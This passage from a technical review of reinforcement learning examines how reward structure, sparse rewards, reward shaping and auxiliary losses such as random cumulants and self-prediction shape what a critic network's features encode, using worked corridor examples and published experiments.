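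Wijmans and colleagues then compared the networks' responses to the same images with a measure that ignores differences such as the order or scale of the features. Networks that start from different random weights never match exactly, even if they learn the same task. But two networks trained on different objects differed no more than two networks trained on the same ones. The result held in four further environments and for a second network design. Agents that reused frozen features from one set of objects also learned the other set in fewer steps than agents that started from scratch.

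The comparison covers only the visual encoder, the layers shared by the actor and critic that turn an image into 256 numbers, so it does not show that reward has no effect on the agent's features. The name of the target object enters the network after the encoder, which therefore processes each image without information about which object currently earns reward. Reward could still be encoded in the later layers, which the study did not examine. Each set also contained many objects spread around the rooms, so both groups of agents needed to recognise much the same surroundings. Wijmans and colleagues name the similarity of the two tasks as the main limitation of their results.

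In a second experiment in the same paper, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to reach a given point in an apartment that had six versions, each with the furniture in different places. One group of agents trained on three versions and another group on the other three. The encoders were again as similar across the two groups as within them. The features did not change measurably when the rewarded objects changed or when the layout changed. They are probably general visual features that help an agent move around furnished rooms, since by the two replacement tests they seem to be neither a map nor reward content.

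Wang and colleagues moved the reward much more often, but only after training the features. Their DQN agent learned to reach one goal in a maze of 15 by 15 cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They then froze its features and trained a new value network on them for each of 173 goal positions. They counted the features as having transferred if the new agent learned faster than one trained from scratch. They used the successor representation to rank the new goals by similarity to the old one, so a goal just behind a wall counted as distant.

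Even with the same environment and reward, whether the learned features were specialised or reusable depended heavily on the activation function, the operation that produces each feature's final value. With the standard ReLU function, features learned from the main reward alone were worse on average than starting from scratch. Many ReLU networks, including many with an auxiliary loss, did very well on goals near the original one but failed on distant ones, where some did almost as badly as an agent given the raw image. Another function, FTA, turns each number into 20 outputs that are mostly zero. It produced features that worked for nearly all goals, even without an auxiliary loss.

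The ReLU result suggests that those critics encode rewards, and a measure of diversity supports this. Wang and colleagues call a representation diverse if it separates states even when their values are similar, so a critic with a single feature proportional to V would have low diversity. The ReLU networks had low to medium diversity, and those with low diversity transferred poorly. The FTA networks were more diverse than any ReLU network.

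When Wang and colleagues replaced the new value networks, which had two hidden layers, with a single list of weights, no pretrained features outperformed learning from scratch, whatever the activation function or auxiliary loss. The agents therefore could not adapt to a new reward efficiently by changing only w in the formula V = Φw, as they could if Φ were a good map. The features might still have contained the necessary information in a form that a linear head cannot use. The maze agents were also DQN networks, which choose actions as well as estimate values, and their behaviour while learning the first goal determined which states they saw most often.

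Features can be useful without being more map-like than random ones, at least as measured by dynamics awareness. Wang and colleagues also trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on three Atari games and reused its features in other modes of the same games, which change details such as the speed and type of traffic. The features generally helped, and training had raised every property they measured except dynamics awareness. These modes change the dynamics as well as the difficulty, so the experiment does not cleanly test whether the features encode rewards.

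### The missing comparison

Naderi and colleagues unintentionally came close to a direct test. Their first agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas losing health did. In 72% of these cases, the critic predicted a negative return immediately before the agent entered the lava. They then trained a second agent from the same random seed with an extra penalty of 2 for dying. This agent stopped ending episodes this way, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often. The game's transitions were the same and only the reward had changed, so running the editing tests on both critics would have shown which of the first critic's dependences came from its reward. For the second agent, however, the paper reports only behaviour.

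No published study seems to have compared the features of separate critics trained on different rewards in the same environment. Such a study would need critics that share no layers with an actor, and several random seeds for each reward, as in the robot experiments. To keep the policy constant, the researchers could record the experience of one fixed policy and train every critic on it, changing only the reward attached to each state. They would also need a second set of runs that changes the transitions and keeps the reward.

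The experiment should also use rewards for which a map and a value function would give clearly different features. For the corridor critic whose features are the constant and V, moving the reward to the other end turns the second direction by 31°, which might be hard to tell from the differences between random seeds. Placing rewards at both ends turns it by 75°. The left-against-right eigenvector would not change in either case, but it cannot express how V varies when both ends have reward. An ordinary critic would therefore have to add or change a feature, and the experiment would show whether it still kept the map.

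## How sparse rewards and reward shaping change what the critic encodes

In many tasks, nearly every state gives no reward, and early in training the agent may not have found any reward at all. Until it does, the critic cannot learn where the rewards are. The transitions it trains on still contain information about the environment's structure, but predicting value doesn't require encoding it. Given the rewards seen so far, every state's value is zero, and the critic can predict zero without distinguishing between states.

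Designers often respond to sparse rewards with reward shaping, adding rewards that guide the agent. Shaping changes the values the critic has to learn, sometimes without changing which behaviour is best. A critic's features can therefore change a lot even when the agent's task stays the same.

### How a critic learns to predict zero

A critic computes value as V = Φw, where Φ is the features and w is the head, so it can predict zero value by shrinking the head, shrinking the features, or making the features cancel each other. In the single-head case that Lyle and Rowland warned about, the head shrinks and feature learning stops.

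Such a critic may learn little, as the corridor shows. Suppose there is no reward and the critic starts with the two features used earlier, which mark states 1 and 4. The head gives each a weight of 0.3, and the features and head learn equally fast. TD learning drives both weights to zero, and the features end up at (0.95, 0.04, 0.04, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.95). The output is now correct in every state, but the features have changed little. The largest principal angle between their span and that of the first two eigenvectors of P has fallen only from 45° to 40°. With many fixed heads, the angle fell to 0.6° by time 5.

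If both weights start at 1 instead, they settle at 0.71 and the features change until they cancel, ending at (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). These are the same feature with opposite signs, so the critic has lost one of its two directions. The remaining direction separates the two ends of the corridor only because the initial features did. Whether the head shrinks to zero or the features cancel depends on which is smaller at the start, since training reduces the squared size of both by the same amount.

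Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when a model has many fixed heads and receives no reward, its features converge to zero in every state, because the head weights cannot shrink instead. As the features shrink, their span approaches that of the top eigenvectors, so they capture the environment's structure more accurately even as their magnitude falls.

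Researchers measure this loss with the singular values of Φ, which give the strength of the features along each independent direction. To compute the feature rank, Lyle and colleagues divide Φ by the square root of the number of states and count the singular values above a fixed threshold, such as 0.01. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of their total. It doesn't depend on the features' overall scale, so it cannot detect features that all shrink together. The table tracks the corridor's two features under many fixed heads.

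| Time | Largest angle to the first two eigenvectors | Scaled singular values | Feature rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.6° | 0.21 and 0.075 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0° | 0.048 and 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0° | 0.006 and almost 0 | 0 | 1 |

By time 20, the angle indicates a perfect map, although almost nothing but the constant pattern is left.

### Rank loss in trained networks

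Effective rank can also fall in tasks with plenty of reward. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in networks that learn action values on Atari games and simulated control tasks. When the networks learned from a fixed set of recorded experience, effective rank dropped after an initial period. On Atari, it often fell to between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512. Four times as much recorded data did not prevent the drop. When agents collected their own data, more updates per step of experience made the drop happen sooner, and performance generally fell with it.

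Kumar and colleagues then looked for the cause. The rank still collapsed when they reinitialised the network before each round of fitting, and when they evaluated one fixed policy instead of improving it. It did not collapse when they trained the network on Monte Carlo returns, or directly on the correct values in a small grid. They conclude that bootstrapping is central to the problem.

Their theory suggests what might survive. It assumes that each round of training fits the targets only approximately, as if a smoothing matrix A had been applied to them. If the estimates start at zero, the estimate after k rounds is A times M_k times r, where

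M_k = I + γPA + (γPA)² + … (k terms).

Without the smoothing, this is the series for the successor representation, cut off after k terms. In the corridor, its four singular values would all be 1 after one round and would then approach the amplification factors, which range from 0.61 to 10. Kumar and colleagues prove, under a condition on γPA, that the singular values generally become more unequal over time. The directions that persist under both the environment's dynamics and the network's smoothing come to dominate, and these could include the slow patterns of a map. A low effective rank therefore shows that a critic separates states in fewer ways, but not whether those ways describe the environment or the reward.

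### Losing the capacity to learn

Lyle and colleagues focused on whether a network can still learn something new. They define its target-fitting capacity by how closely it can match new target functions after a limited amount of further training. In one experiment, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to match the outputs of a random network, which they replaced 30 times. Small networks did progressively worse on later targets, while those with about a million parameters improved.

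Lyle and colleagues then gave partly trained Atari agents random targets to fit. In most games, including those with frequent rewards, the agents became modestly worse at this as training went on. Feature rank fell consistently only where rewards were sparse. It collapsed most sharply in QR-DQN on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. QR-DQN has many output heads that predict different parts of the distribution of returns, so without reward all of them learn to output zero. It is the practical agent closest to the many-head model, although its heads also learn. Lyle and colleagues add that features near zero can get stuck there in a ReLU network, because a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no updates.

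They also found that Rainbow agents with a high feature rank tended to score better on the games where Rainbow falls short of human players. They call a sufficiently high rank necessary for progress, citing an agent that learned a sparse-reward version of Pong only after its features recovered from collapse. This evidence is weaker than "necessary" implies, because an agent that never finds reward will have both a low score and a low feature rank.

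Intervening on the features is a better test. Lyle and colleagues added heads that had to keep reproducing a scaled copy of their initial outputs, a method called Initial Feature Regularization. It greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, even for an agent that explored only by occasional random actions and scored nothing without it. Supplying random features next to the learned ones did not help, so the benefit seems to come from how the method affects training throughout the network. The method slowed learning in some other games, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed most of that loss.

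This method preserves functions that the network could express before it had seen the environment, so these features encode neither the environment's structure nor its rewards. They may separate states that a collapsed critic would merge, which makes them useful when a reward appears, but they would separate the same states even if the walls were in different places. Predicting random cumulants, which are randomly generated rewards, also prevents collapse, but it makes the features depend on the environment's transitions.

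More recent work calls the general problem plasticity loss, and most of it is not about sparse rewards. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where "sparsity" refers to missing connections in the network, attributes plasticity loss mainly to unstable learning targets. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, late in training, large networks with all their connections had a growing share of inactive units in the critic and very small updates, while large networks with many connections removed largely avoided both.

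*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in two simulated locomotion tasks with noisy observations, the critic lost plasticity fastest in the earliest stages of training, and more noise increased the loss. Resetting the network periodically eventually led to a phase with almost no plasticity loss between resets. When resets were combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, plasticity dropped after every reset.

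If the critical period is early, sparse rewards are a particular risk, because an agent is least likely to have found any reward by then. But they need not damage a critic in the same way as unstable targets, which make it fit one function after another. Before the first reward, the critic's target is close to zero, so it has almost nothing to fit. These studies also measure the ability to learn, so they do not show whether a critic that loses plasticity loses its map of the environment first.

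### When the agent first finds a reward

A critic that predicts zero everywhere has a TD error equal to the reward. Its first informative update therefore depends only on the reward, and the effect of that update depends on how the critic came to predict zero.

If the head has shrunk but the features are intact, a reward can change the head immediately. In the corridor critic whose weights fell from 0.3 to zero, a reward in state 4 increases the weight on the second feature, which is 0.95 there. If the features have shrunk but the head has not, learning adds to each feature a copy of r multiplied by that feature's weight, so the critic rebuilds its features from the reward. If the head and features are both zero, neither changes, and the same happens in a ReLU network whose last hidden units are inactive in every state, whatever its weights. Lyle and colleagues point out that two networks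 with the same zero output can therefore differ greatly in how easily they learn.

Bootstrapping then carries the reward back to earlier states, one stage per update in the environments of Li and colleagues. Until the reward reaches an early stage, the training targets do not require that stage's critic to keep or build particular features, so its features depend on how it was initialised and how it learned to output zero.

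A critic can predict near-zero values in part of an environment without having collapsed. In Crafter, the critic of Naderi and colleagues predicts a value of about zero after the agent has collected the diamond, because little reward remains. It predicts higher values elsewhere, so neither its head nor all its features can be zero. Its features may still distinguish the states after the diamond well.

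### Potential-based shaping

The best-understood form of shaping starts from a potential F, a number for every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of γF(s′) − F(s). Over a sequence of steps, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, and the two cancel. Only the starting potential is left, so the return from any state falls by exactly F. We can also see this from the Bellman equation. The average extra reward is γPF − F, or −(I − γP)F, and multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ gives

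V′ = V − F,

where V′ is the value function with shaping. If the task ends, F must be zero in the final state for the cancellation to be complete.

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value in a given state, so it does not change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this and showed that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment.

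In the corridor with a reward at each end, the random walker's values are V = (5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5). Shaping the reward with the potential F = (0, 1, 2, 3) changes them to (5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5). The difference between left and right, which was absent from V, now accounts for 83% of the variation between states. A critic with one feature could previously treat states 1 and 4 as the same, but now it has to separate them. It can instead merge states 3 and 4, which used to have different values.

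Shaping doesn't change the best policy, which is to go to the nearer end. Without shaping, the expected return from state 3 is 9 for stepping right and 8.1 for stepping left, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. With shaping, the returns are 7 and 6.1, so stepping right is still better by 0.9. But the state values under the best policy are now (10, 8, 7, 7), and an observer could easily conclude from them that the left end is the only goal.

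The new left–right content comes from a reward that the designer added, and the potential (3, 2, 1, 0) would reverse it without any change to P. It can still mislead the replacement test because it looks like topology, since F numbers the states in order along the corridor. If the environment had no reward of its own, the shaped critic would learn −F, whatever F was. A shaped critic can therefore contain a map that it did not learn from the transitions.

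### Shaping as a different starting point

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two agents that store a separate estimate for each action in each state. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but its initial estimates are higher by each state's potential. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every update, because the potential affects the TD error in the same way whether it comes from the reward or the stored estimates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on differences between the estimates for a state. For such an agent, shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the initial estimates.

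The result carries over to a neural critic if we add F to the network's output as a fixed term outside the network. The sum F + Φw, trained without shaping, has the same TD errors as Φw trained with it, so the network gets the same updates on the same data. With shaping, the network has to learn only the difference between V and F. This can simplify its features if F resembles V, or complicate them, as in the example above. The result may not hold if we instead adjust the network's weights so that its initial outputs equal F, because this also changes its features and how it generalises. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still benefit agents with a restricted representation of the state, and leaves this case open. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for the equivalence as unrealistically strict.

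The extreme case is a potential equal to V itself. In the corridor, F = (5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5) makes all of the random walker's shaped values zero. A critic that starts at zero is already right, even though the agent still receives a reward of 0.45 or −0.45 at each step. These rewards are positive when a step was better than average and negative when it was worse, and they cancel out over many steps. The values the critic has to learn are therefore the same as in an environment without reward, and its features might shrink or stay as they were for the reasons already described.

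When the potential is the optimal policy's value function, optimal actions have a shaped value of zero and all others have a negative one, so the agent only needs to recognise which actions give zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even with this potential, learning speed in a 25-by-25 grid depended on the initial estimates. If they are zero, an untried bad action looks as good as an optimal one, so the agent has to try it. Ideally, the estimates start slightly below zero but above the value of any bad action, because the estimate for the first optimal action the agent tries then rises above the rest.

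### Using the map as a potential

A designer who lacks a good potential can take one from the environment's structure. Tse and colleagues did this with the top eigenvectors of the successor and default representations. In the four grids described earlier, the shortest path to the goal crosses the −20 tiles, so the best route goes around them.

The corridor from the earlier example, with a reward of −1 in state 3, shows how the two potentials differ. The top eigenvector of the default representation is (0.79, 0.55, 0.16, 0.22), so a step from state 2 to state 3 gets a shaping reward of −0.41, while a step from state 2 to state 1 gets 0.16. The top eigenvector of the successor representation is constant, so every step gets −0.05, which gives the agent no guidance. In the grids, where episodes end at a goal, this eigenvector varies, but not with the position of the low-reward tiles.

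Tse and colleagues trained agents on the sum of the environment's reward, weighted by 1 − β, and the shaping reward, weighted by β. They compared the two potentials with no shaping and with an earlier method that penalises the squared difference between the successor eigenvector's values at the next state and at the goal. They chose the best step size and β for each method, then ran it 50 times with new random seeds. The default representation produced clearly higher returns than every alternative, but the two potentials performed very similarly in grids without the costly tiles, where the two representations have the same eigenvectors.

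The potentials do not change which policy is best for the environment's reward as long as β is below 1, so the difference comes from how the agents learned. The successor potential led them along the short, low-reward path, while the default potential led them around it. The agents had both eigenvectors before training, which gives shaping an advantage over the unshaped baseline, since an agent would normally have to learn them first.

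With a potential e that is zero at the goal, the mixed reward gives the values (1 − β)V − βe, so a higher β reduces the share of the environment's own reward in the values and increases that of the eigenvector. At β = 1, which the search also included, the environment's reward disappears and the values are −e for every policy. The agents stored their estimates in tables, so the experiment shows that the choice of potential affects learning, but not how a deep critic's features would respond. The calculation suggests that a critic trained with the successor potential has to fit a copy of the map, while one trained with the default potential has to fit a map that already includes the costs.

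### Bonuses that change the policy

A bonus that is not potential-based can change the best policy. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a well-known case in which researchers were teaching an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

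The same thing happens in the corridor with a reward at each end if the agent also earns a bonus of 2 for each step to the right. Staying at one end is worth a total of 10, but alternating between states 3 and 4 is worth 14.7 from state 4, because every return to state 4 earns the bonus again. The best policy now moves right from every state until it reaches this loop, and its values are (17.2, 15.7, 15.3, 14.7). The values fall as the agent moves right because there are fewer bonuses left to collect. A potential-based bonus would cancel the gain from stepping right whenever the agent stepped left.

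Like potential-based shaping, this bonus changes the values of any fixed policy, but it also changes the policy the agent learns and therefore P.

Adding the same constant c to every reward has much less effect. It raises every value by c/(1 − γ), so adding 0.1 to each reward in the corridor raises every value by 1. This shifts the values along the constant pattern and is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. The best policy stays the same if the task never ends. If the task can end, the best policy may change, because a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the task and a negative one rewards it for finishing early.

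Frequent reward does not guarantee informative features. If the only reward in the corridor is 0.1 in every state, V is 1 everywhere. The features in the many-head model no longer shrink to zero, but each one has the same value in every state, so they do not distinguish between states.

The table applies each change to the corridor with a reward at each end. The values are those of the random walker.

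| Change to the reward | Values | Patterns in the values | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 | Constant, ends against middle | Go to the nearer end and stay |
| Remove all reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | All policies are equal |
| Add 0.1 in every state | 6.5, 5.5, 5.5, 6.5 | Constant, ends against middle | Unchanged |
| Potential (0, 1, 2, 3) | 5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 | All four | Unchanged |
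| Potential equal to V | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | Unchanged |
| Bonus of 2 per step right | 14.0, 12.6, 11.9, 11.5 | All four | Alternate between states 3 and 4 |

Every change alters the value function, but whether it alters the features depends on which value functions they could already express. A critic with one indicator feature per state can adapt to every row by changing only its weights. A critic whose only two features are a constant and an ends-against-middle pattern can adapt to the added constant by changing one weight, and to either row of zeros by setting both weights to zero. It needs new features for the potential (0, 1, 2, 3) and for the bonus, because both require different values on the left and right.

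## How auxiliary losses change what the critic encodes

An auxiliary loss trains the critic's network to predict something besides value from the same features. Unlike reward shaping, it doesn't change the values the critic has to learn. Both objectives update the features Φ, but only value errors update the value head w. Fitting V fixes only one direction in the span of the features, so an auxiliary loss can determine much of the rest.

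### What the prediction targets depend on

We can sort auxiliary losses by whether their targets depend on the reward, the transitions, or both. For the random walker in the corridor with a reward at each end, the last column of the table lists the states a critic must tell apart to predict each target exactly.

| Target | Depends on transitions | Depends on the task's reward | States the features must separate |
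|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | Yes | No | All four |
| The network's own next features | Yes | No | None |
| Immediate reward | No | Yes | Ends from middle |
| Reward now and one step later, given the action | Yes | Yes | All four |
| Bisimulation distances | Yes | Yes | Ends from middle |
| Values of random rewards | Yes | No | All four |
| Values of the task's reward at other discounts | Yes | Yes | Ends from middle |
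| Values of the task's reward for the always-right policy | Yes | Yes | All four |

Some losses that use the reward force the critic to separate left from right, although V does not require this. Stepping left from state 1 gives the agent an immediate reward and another on the next step, while stepping left from state 4 gives only the immediate reward. A critic that predicts the reward at both steps for a known action must therefore distinguish the two ends.

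*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes immediate-reward prediction as especially useful when rewards are not sparse. If the agent has found no reward, the immediate-reward target and the value target are both zero everywhere, so predicting reward does nothing to prevent the features from collapsing.

### Predicting the next features

A common auxiliary loss is latent self-prediction, in which a small extra network predicts the next state's features from the current state's. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that features with the same value in every state predict themselves perfectly. Such features encode neither the environment's structure nor its rewards, so the loss has to be combined with another objective.

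Ni and colleagues prove that combining feature prediction with value learning can make the features determine the expected reward, which neither guarantees alone. This holds if the features predict the distribution of the features at the next step for each action, and the critic's action values are optimal. The proof rearranges the Bellman equation so that the expected reward for an action equals its value minus γ times the expected value of the best next action. Both terms can be computed from the critic and the feature predictor.

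The same holds for state values in the corridor with a reward at each end. Suppose the critic has two features, the constant and the ends-against-middle pattern. Both are eigenvectors of P, so each feature's average at the next step can be predicted exactly from its current value. The state values are (5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5), and the average next value is 5 from every state. Subtracting 0.9 × 5 from the state values leaves (1, 0, 0, 1), which is the reward.

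This example also shows that self-prediction need not produce a map of the corridor. If the predictor is linear, the critic's features can satisfy both objectives only if they span a space that contains V and that P maps into itself. Any such space contains r, because r = V − γPV, so it also contains Pr, P²r and so on. The smallest such space is therefore the span of the full Krylov set. With rewards at both ends, that space leaves out the left-against-right pattern, even though the self-prediction target does not include reward.

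The result changes if the predictor receives the action, as it does in the definitions of Ni and colleagues. A step left from state 1 leads to an end, while a step left from state 4 leads to the middle, so states 1 and 4 can no longer share features. States 2 and 3 separate for the same reason. Four indicator features, one per state, would satisfy this loss, so it limits which states a critic can merge but doesn't force the critic to give neighbouring states similar features.

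Ni and colleagues use these conditions to classify earlier agents. The planning agent MuZero trains its features on values and rewards. DeepMDP, EfficientZero and TD-MPC add next-feature prediction, while SPR trains on values and next features without a reward loss. By the theorem, SPR's features would still determine the reward if both objectives reached their optimum, so the lack of a reward loss is no reason to expect its features to lack reward information.

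In practice, the effect of self-prediction varies widely. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an actor-critic algorithm whose critic has an encoder φ and a value head. For a state x and action a followed by x′ and a′, the auxiliary loss is

|f(φ(x, a)) − φ(x′, a′)|²,

where f is the extra predictor. The loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that it helps the critic to retain information when the reward is uninformative.

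That conjecture depends on how the network learns, because features that are zero everywhere also minimise this loss. Until the agent finds a reward, a critic with these collapsed features fits both objectives perfectly. Many agents compute the target with a frozen or slowly updated copy of the encoder, so that the network cannot reduce the error directly by changing the target. Ni and colleagues argue that this can produce self-predictive features without collapse.

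There is also some evidence that reward prediction adds little to value learning. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), cooperating agents learned to predict rewards and each other's movements as well as values. Reward prediction affected learning less than motion prediction did, which the paper attributes to reward prediction's high correlation with the critic. This explanation is plausible because both depend on the same reward signal, but the result concerns performance and does not show what the critic encodes.

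### Random cumulants

The many-head model described earlier encodes the environment's structure only briefly, because its features shrink to zero when there is no reward and become copies of the value function V when there is. Lyle and Rowland show that giving each head its own random reward, called a cumulant, removes both problems. The agent isn't trained to maximize these cumulants.

The derivation is the same as before, except that head m now predicts the value of its own random reward rᵐ under the current policy. Each head adds its reward, multiplied by its fixed random weights, to the change in the features. Over many heads, these products add up to a random matrix Z, which has one row per state and one column per feature. Z replaces the term that came from the task's reward, so the features follow

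dΦ_t/dt = −(I − γP)Φ_t + Z.

With Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹, the successor representation, they settle at

Φ_∞ = ΨZ.

Each final feature is thus the value function of a random reward. Each column of Z has covariance Σ, the covariance matrix of the random rewards across states, so each feature has covariance ΨΣΨᵀ. The features don't depend on the task's reward, so they remain when that reward is zero.

Suppose one column of Z in the corridor is the random reward (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −1.2). Multiplying it by Ψ gives the feature (0.74, −0.88, −2.02, −3.84), which falls steadily from left to right although the reward does not. Other draws give other shapes, but the left-against-right pattern tends to be the strongest in the features. If the random rewards are independent across states and have equal variance, each of the three non-constant patterns accounts for a third of their expected variation between states.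 In the features, the left-against-right pattern accounts for 85% of the expected variation, because Ψ multiplies its variance by 2.75².

The main directions of ΨΨᵀ are singular vectors of the successor representation. Like proto-value functions, they suit an agent with no information about the reward. The features of one trained critic are only a random sample biased towards these directions, so two critics with the same environment and policy but different cumulants will have different features, even though neither critic depends on the task's reward.

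Other kinds of extra heads behave differently in the same model:

| What the heads predict | Final features without task reward | Final features with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| The same value, many times | Zero | Multiples of V |
| Values of random rewards | Values of random rewards | Values of random rewards |
| Values at several discounts | Zero | Multiples of V at the average discount |
| Values under several policies | Zero | Values under the average policy |

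In the last two rows, the features encode only one value function even though the heads predict two, which is surprising because predicting different functions should require more varied features. If half the heads use γ = 0.5 and the other half γ = 0.9, the features behave as if every head used 0.7. The same happens if half the heads predict values for an agent that always steps right and half for one that always steps left, with a reward at the right end. The true values are (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10) and (0, 0, 0, 1), but the features settle at multiples of (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97). These are the random walker's values, because the average of the two policies is the random walk.

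The averaging happens because the heads' random weights point in all directions, so each group of heads affects how every feature is trained. Lyle and Rowland suggest initializing each group's weights in directions perpendicular to those of the other groups. The features then split into parts that each converge to the solution for one discount or policy. Someone interpreting a critic trained with several discounts therefore cannot assume that it contains a separate value function for each, at least if its heads change little during training.

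### The Atari tests

In 2021, Lyle and Rowland compared auxiliary losses on the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q\*bert. They tested Double DQN with random cumulants against an ensemble of heads that predict the same values, a method that trains random mixtures of heads, and QR-DQN. They also built a sparse version of Pong in which the agent gets a point for scoring but no penalty when its opponent scores, so it cannot learn just by avoiding penalties.

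The agent with random cumulants generally did well where rewards were sparse, particularly in Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved on the games with frequent rewards, which Lyle and Rowland had not expected, though its learning was unstable in Seaquest. They tried to make sparse versions of three more games by hiding the most common small rewards, but no agent learned to play them reasonably well. They also tuned the random-cumulant agent over more settings than the ensemble and mixture agents, which may explain some of its advantage.

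The cumulants used in practice differ from those in the theory. The reward for each head was the change in one output of a separate random network from one observation to the next, multiplied by 100. If g lists this output for every state, the value function of this reward for a fixed policy is 100(P − I)Ψg. The factor P − I removes the constant pattern and weakens slow ones. If the entries of g were random and independent in the corridor, the left-against-right pattern would make up 24% of the expected variation in the value function, compared with 85% in the theory. A real network's outputs are not independent across images, so the figure for Atari could be quite different. Still, a rise in scores does not show that the features came to encode the game's structure.

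### Moving backgrounds

Structure is useful to a critic only if it bears on the task. Suppose a lamp hangs over the corridor and has a 5% chance of switching on or off at each step, whatever the agent does. The critic's input includes the agent's position and the lamp's state. The lamp's state is the slowest non-constant pattern in P, with an eigenvalue of 0.9, compared with 0.71 for left against right, so proto-value functions would include the lamp before the corridor's layout. With independent random cumulants for the eight combinations of position and lamp, 64% of the expected variation in the features would follow the lamp and 17% would follow left against right. Both patterns pass the replacement test.

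The same problem arises when an agent learns from images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions*, split each observation into a state s and an irrelevant visual factor x, such as a video playing in the background. The probability of the next observation and reward is then

p(s′, r | s, a) × q(x′ | x),

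where a is the action and q describes how the background changes. A network that predicts the next image has to learn both factors. The reward depends only on the first, so predicting rewards gives the network no reason to follow the video, provided that the background is not accidentally correlated with reward during training.

Latent self-prediction falls between the two. In the corridor, a critic can predict its own next features whether or not they track the lamp. A contrastive loss creates more pressure to track the lamp, because it trains the features to pick out the true next observation from a set of alternatives, and the lamp's state helps with that.

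Yang and colleagues built a reward-based loss, CRESP, that trains a network to predict the distribution of the next five rewards from the current image and the next five actions. The network predicts the distribution's characteristic function, the average of e^(i⟨ω, R⟩) over reward sequences R, where ω assigns a weight to each reward. The averages for all ω together determine the distribution. In practice, the network predicts the cosine and sine of ⟨ω, R⟩ for 256 random choices of ω. The actor and critic share the image encoder, but only the critic's loss and CRESP update it.

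They trained agents on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, and tested them in unseen conditions. In one set of experiments the background was a moving video, with two videos used for training and 30 others for testing. In another, the colour of the controlled object changed, more strongly in testing than in training. *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests with one, two and three training environments and added CRESP-T, which uses a transformer as the predictor. The table shows mean returns over the six tasks. DrQ is the same kind of agent without an auxiliary loss, and CURL has a contrastive loss that does not involve the next state.

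| Distraction | Training environments | CRESP | CRESP-T | DrQ | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video background | 1 | 439 | 454 | 499 | 467 |
| Video background | 2 | 649 | 680 | 566 | 533 |
| Video background | 3 | 674 | 672 | 635 | 542 |
| Changing colours | 1 | 444 | 461 | 402 | 266 |
| Changing colours | 2 | 526 | 560 | 350 | 361 |
| Changing colours | 3 | 455 | 544 | 378 | 317 |

Reward prediction helped most with two training environments and with changing colours. It did not help with a single video, although the differences there are about as large as the standard errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that an agent trained with one distraction cannot compare environments to learn which parts of the image matter. A reward-based target therefore does not guarantee that the features leave out the background.

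Both papers also compared reward targets with transition targets, using the same network design and two training videos. In the first paper, on the cart-pole task, predicting the average reward sequence gave higher returns than predicting rewards and transitions together at every sequence length except five. In the second, reward prediction gave higher returns at every length on both the cart-pole task and a simulated running cheetah. These comparisons used three random seeds and a contrastive transition loss, so they are weak evidence about latent self-prediction.

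Measurements of the features only partly support the explanation. Yang and colleagues recorded 100,000 transitions in 20 unseen environments and trained small networks on the agents' frozen features, one to identify the environment, which is irrelevant to the task, and another to recover the simulator's true state. CRESP's features contained the least information about the environment and the most about the state. Plain reward prediction also preserved more of the state than the versions with transition prediction, but it kept almost as much irrelevant information. Wang, Yang and colleagues found the same in their version of the test. So the transition target cannot be the only source of irrelevant information. It also remains unclear why predicting the whole distribution of rewards removed more of this information than predicting the average.

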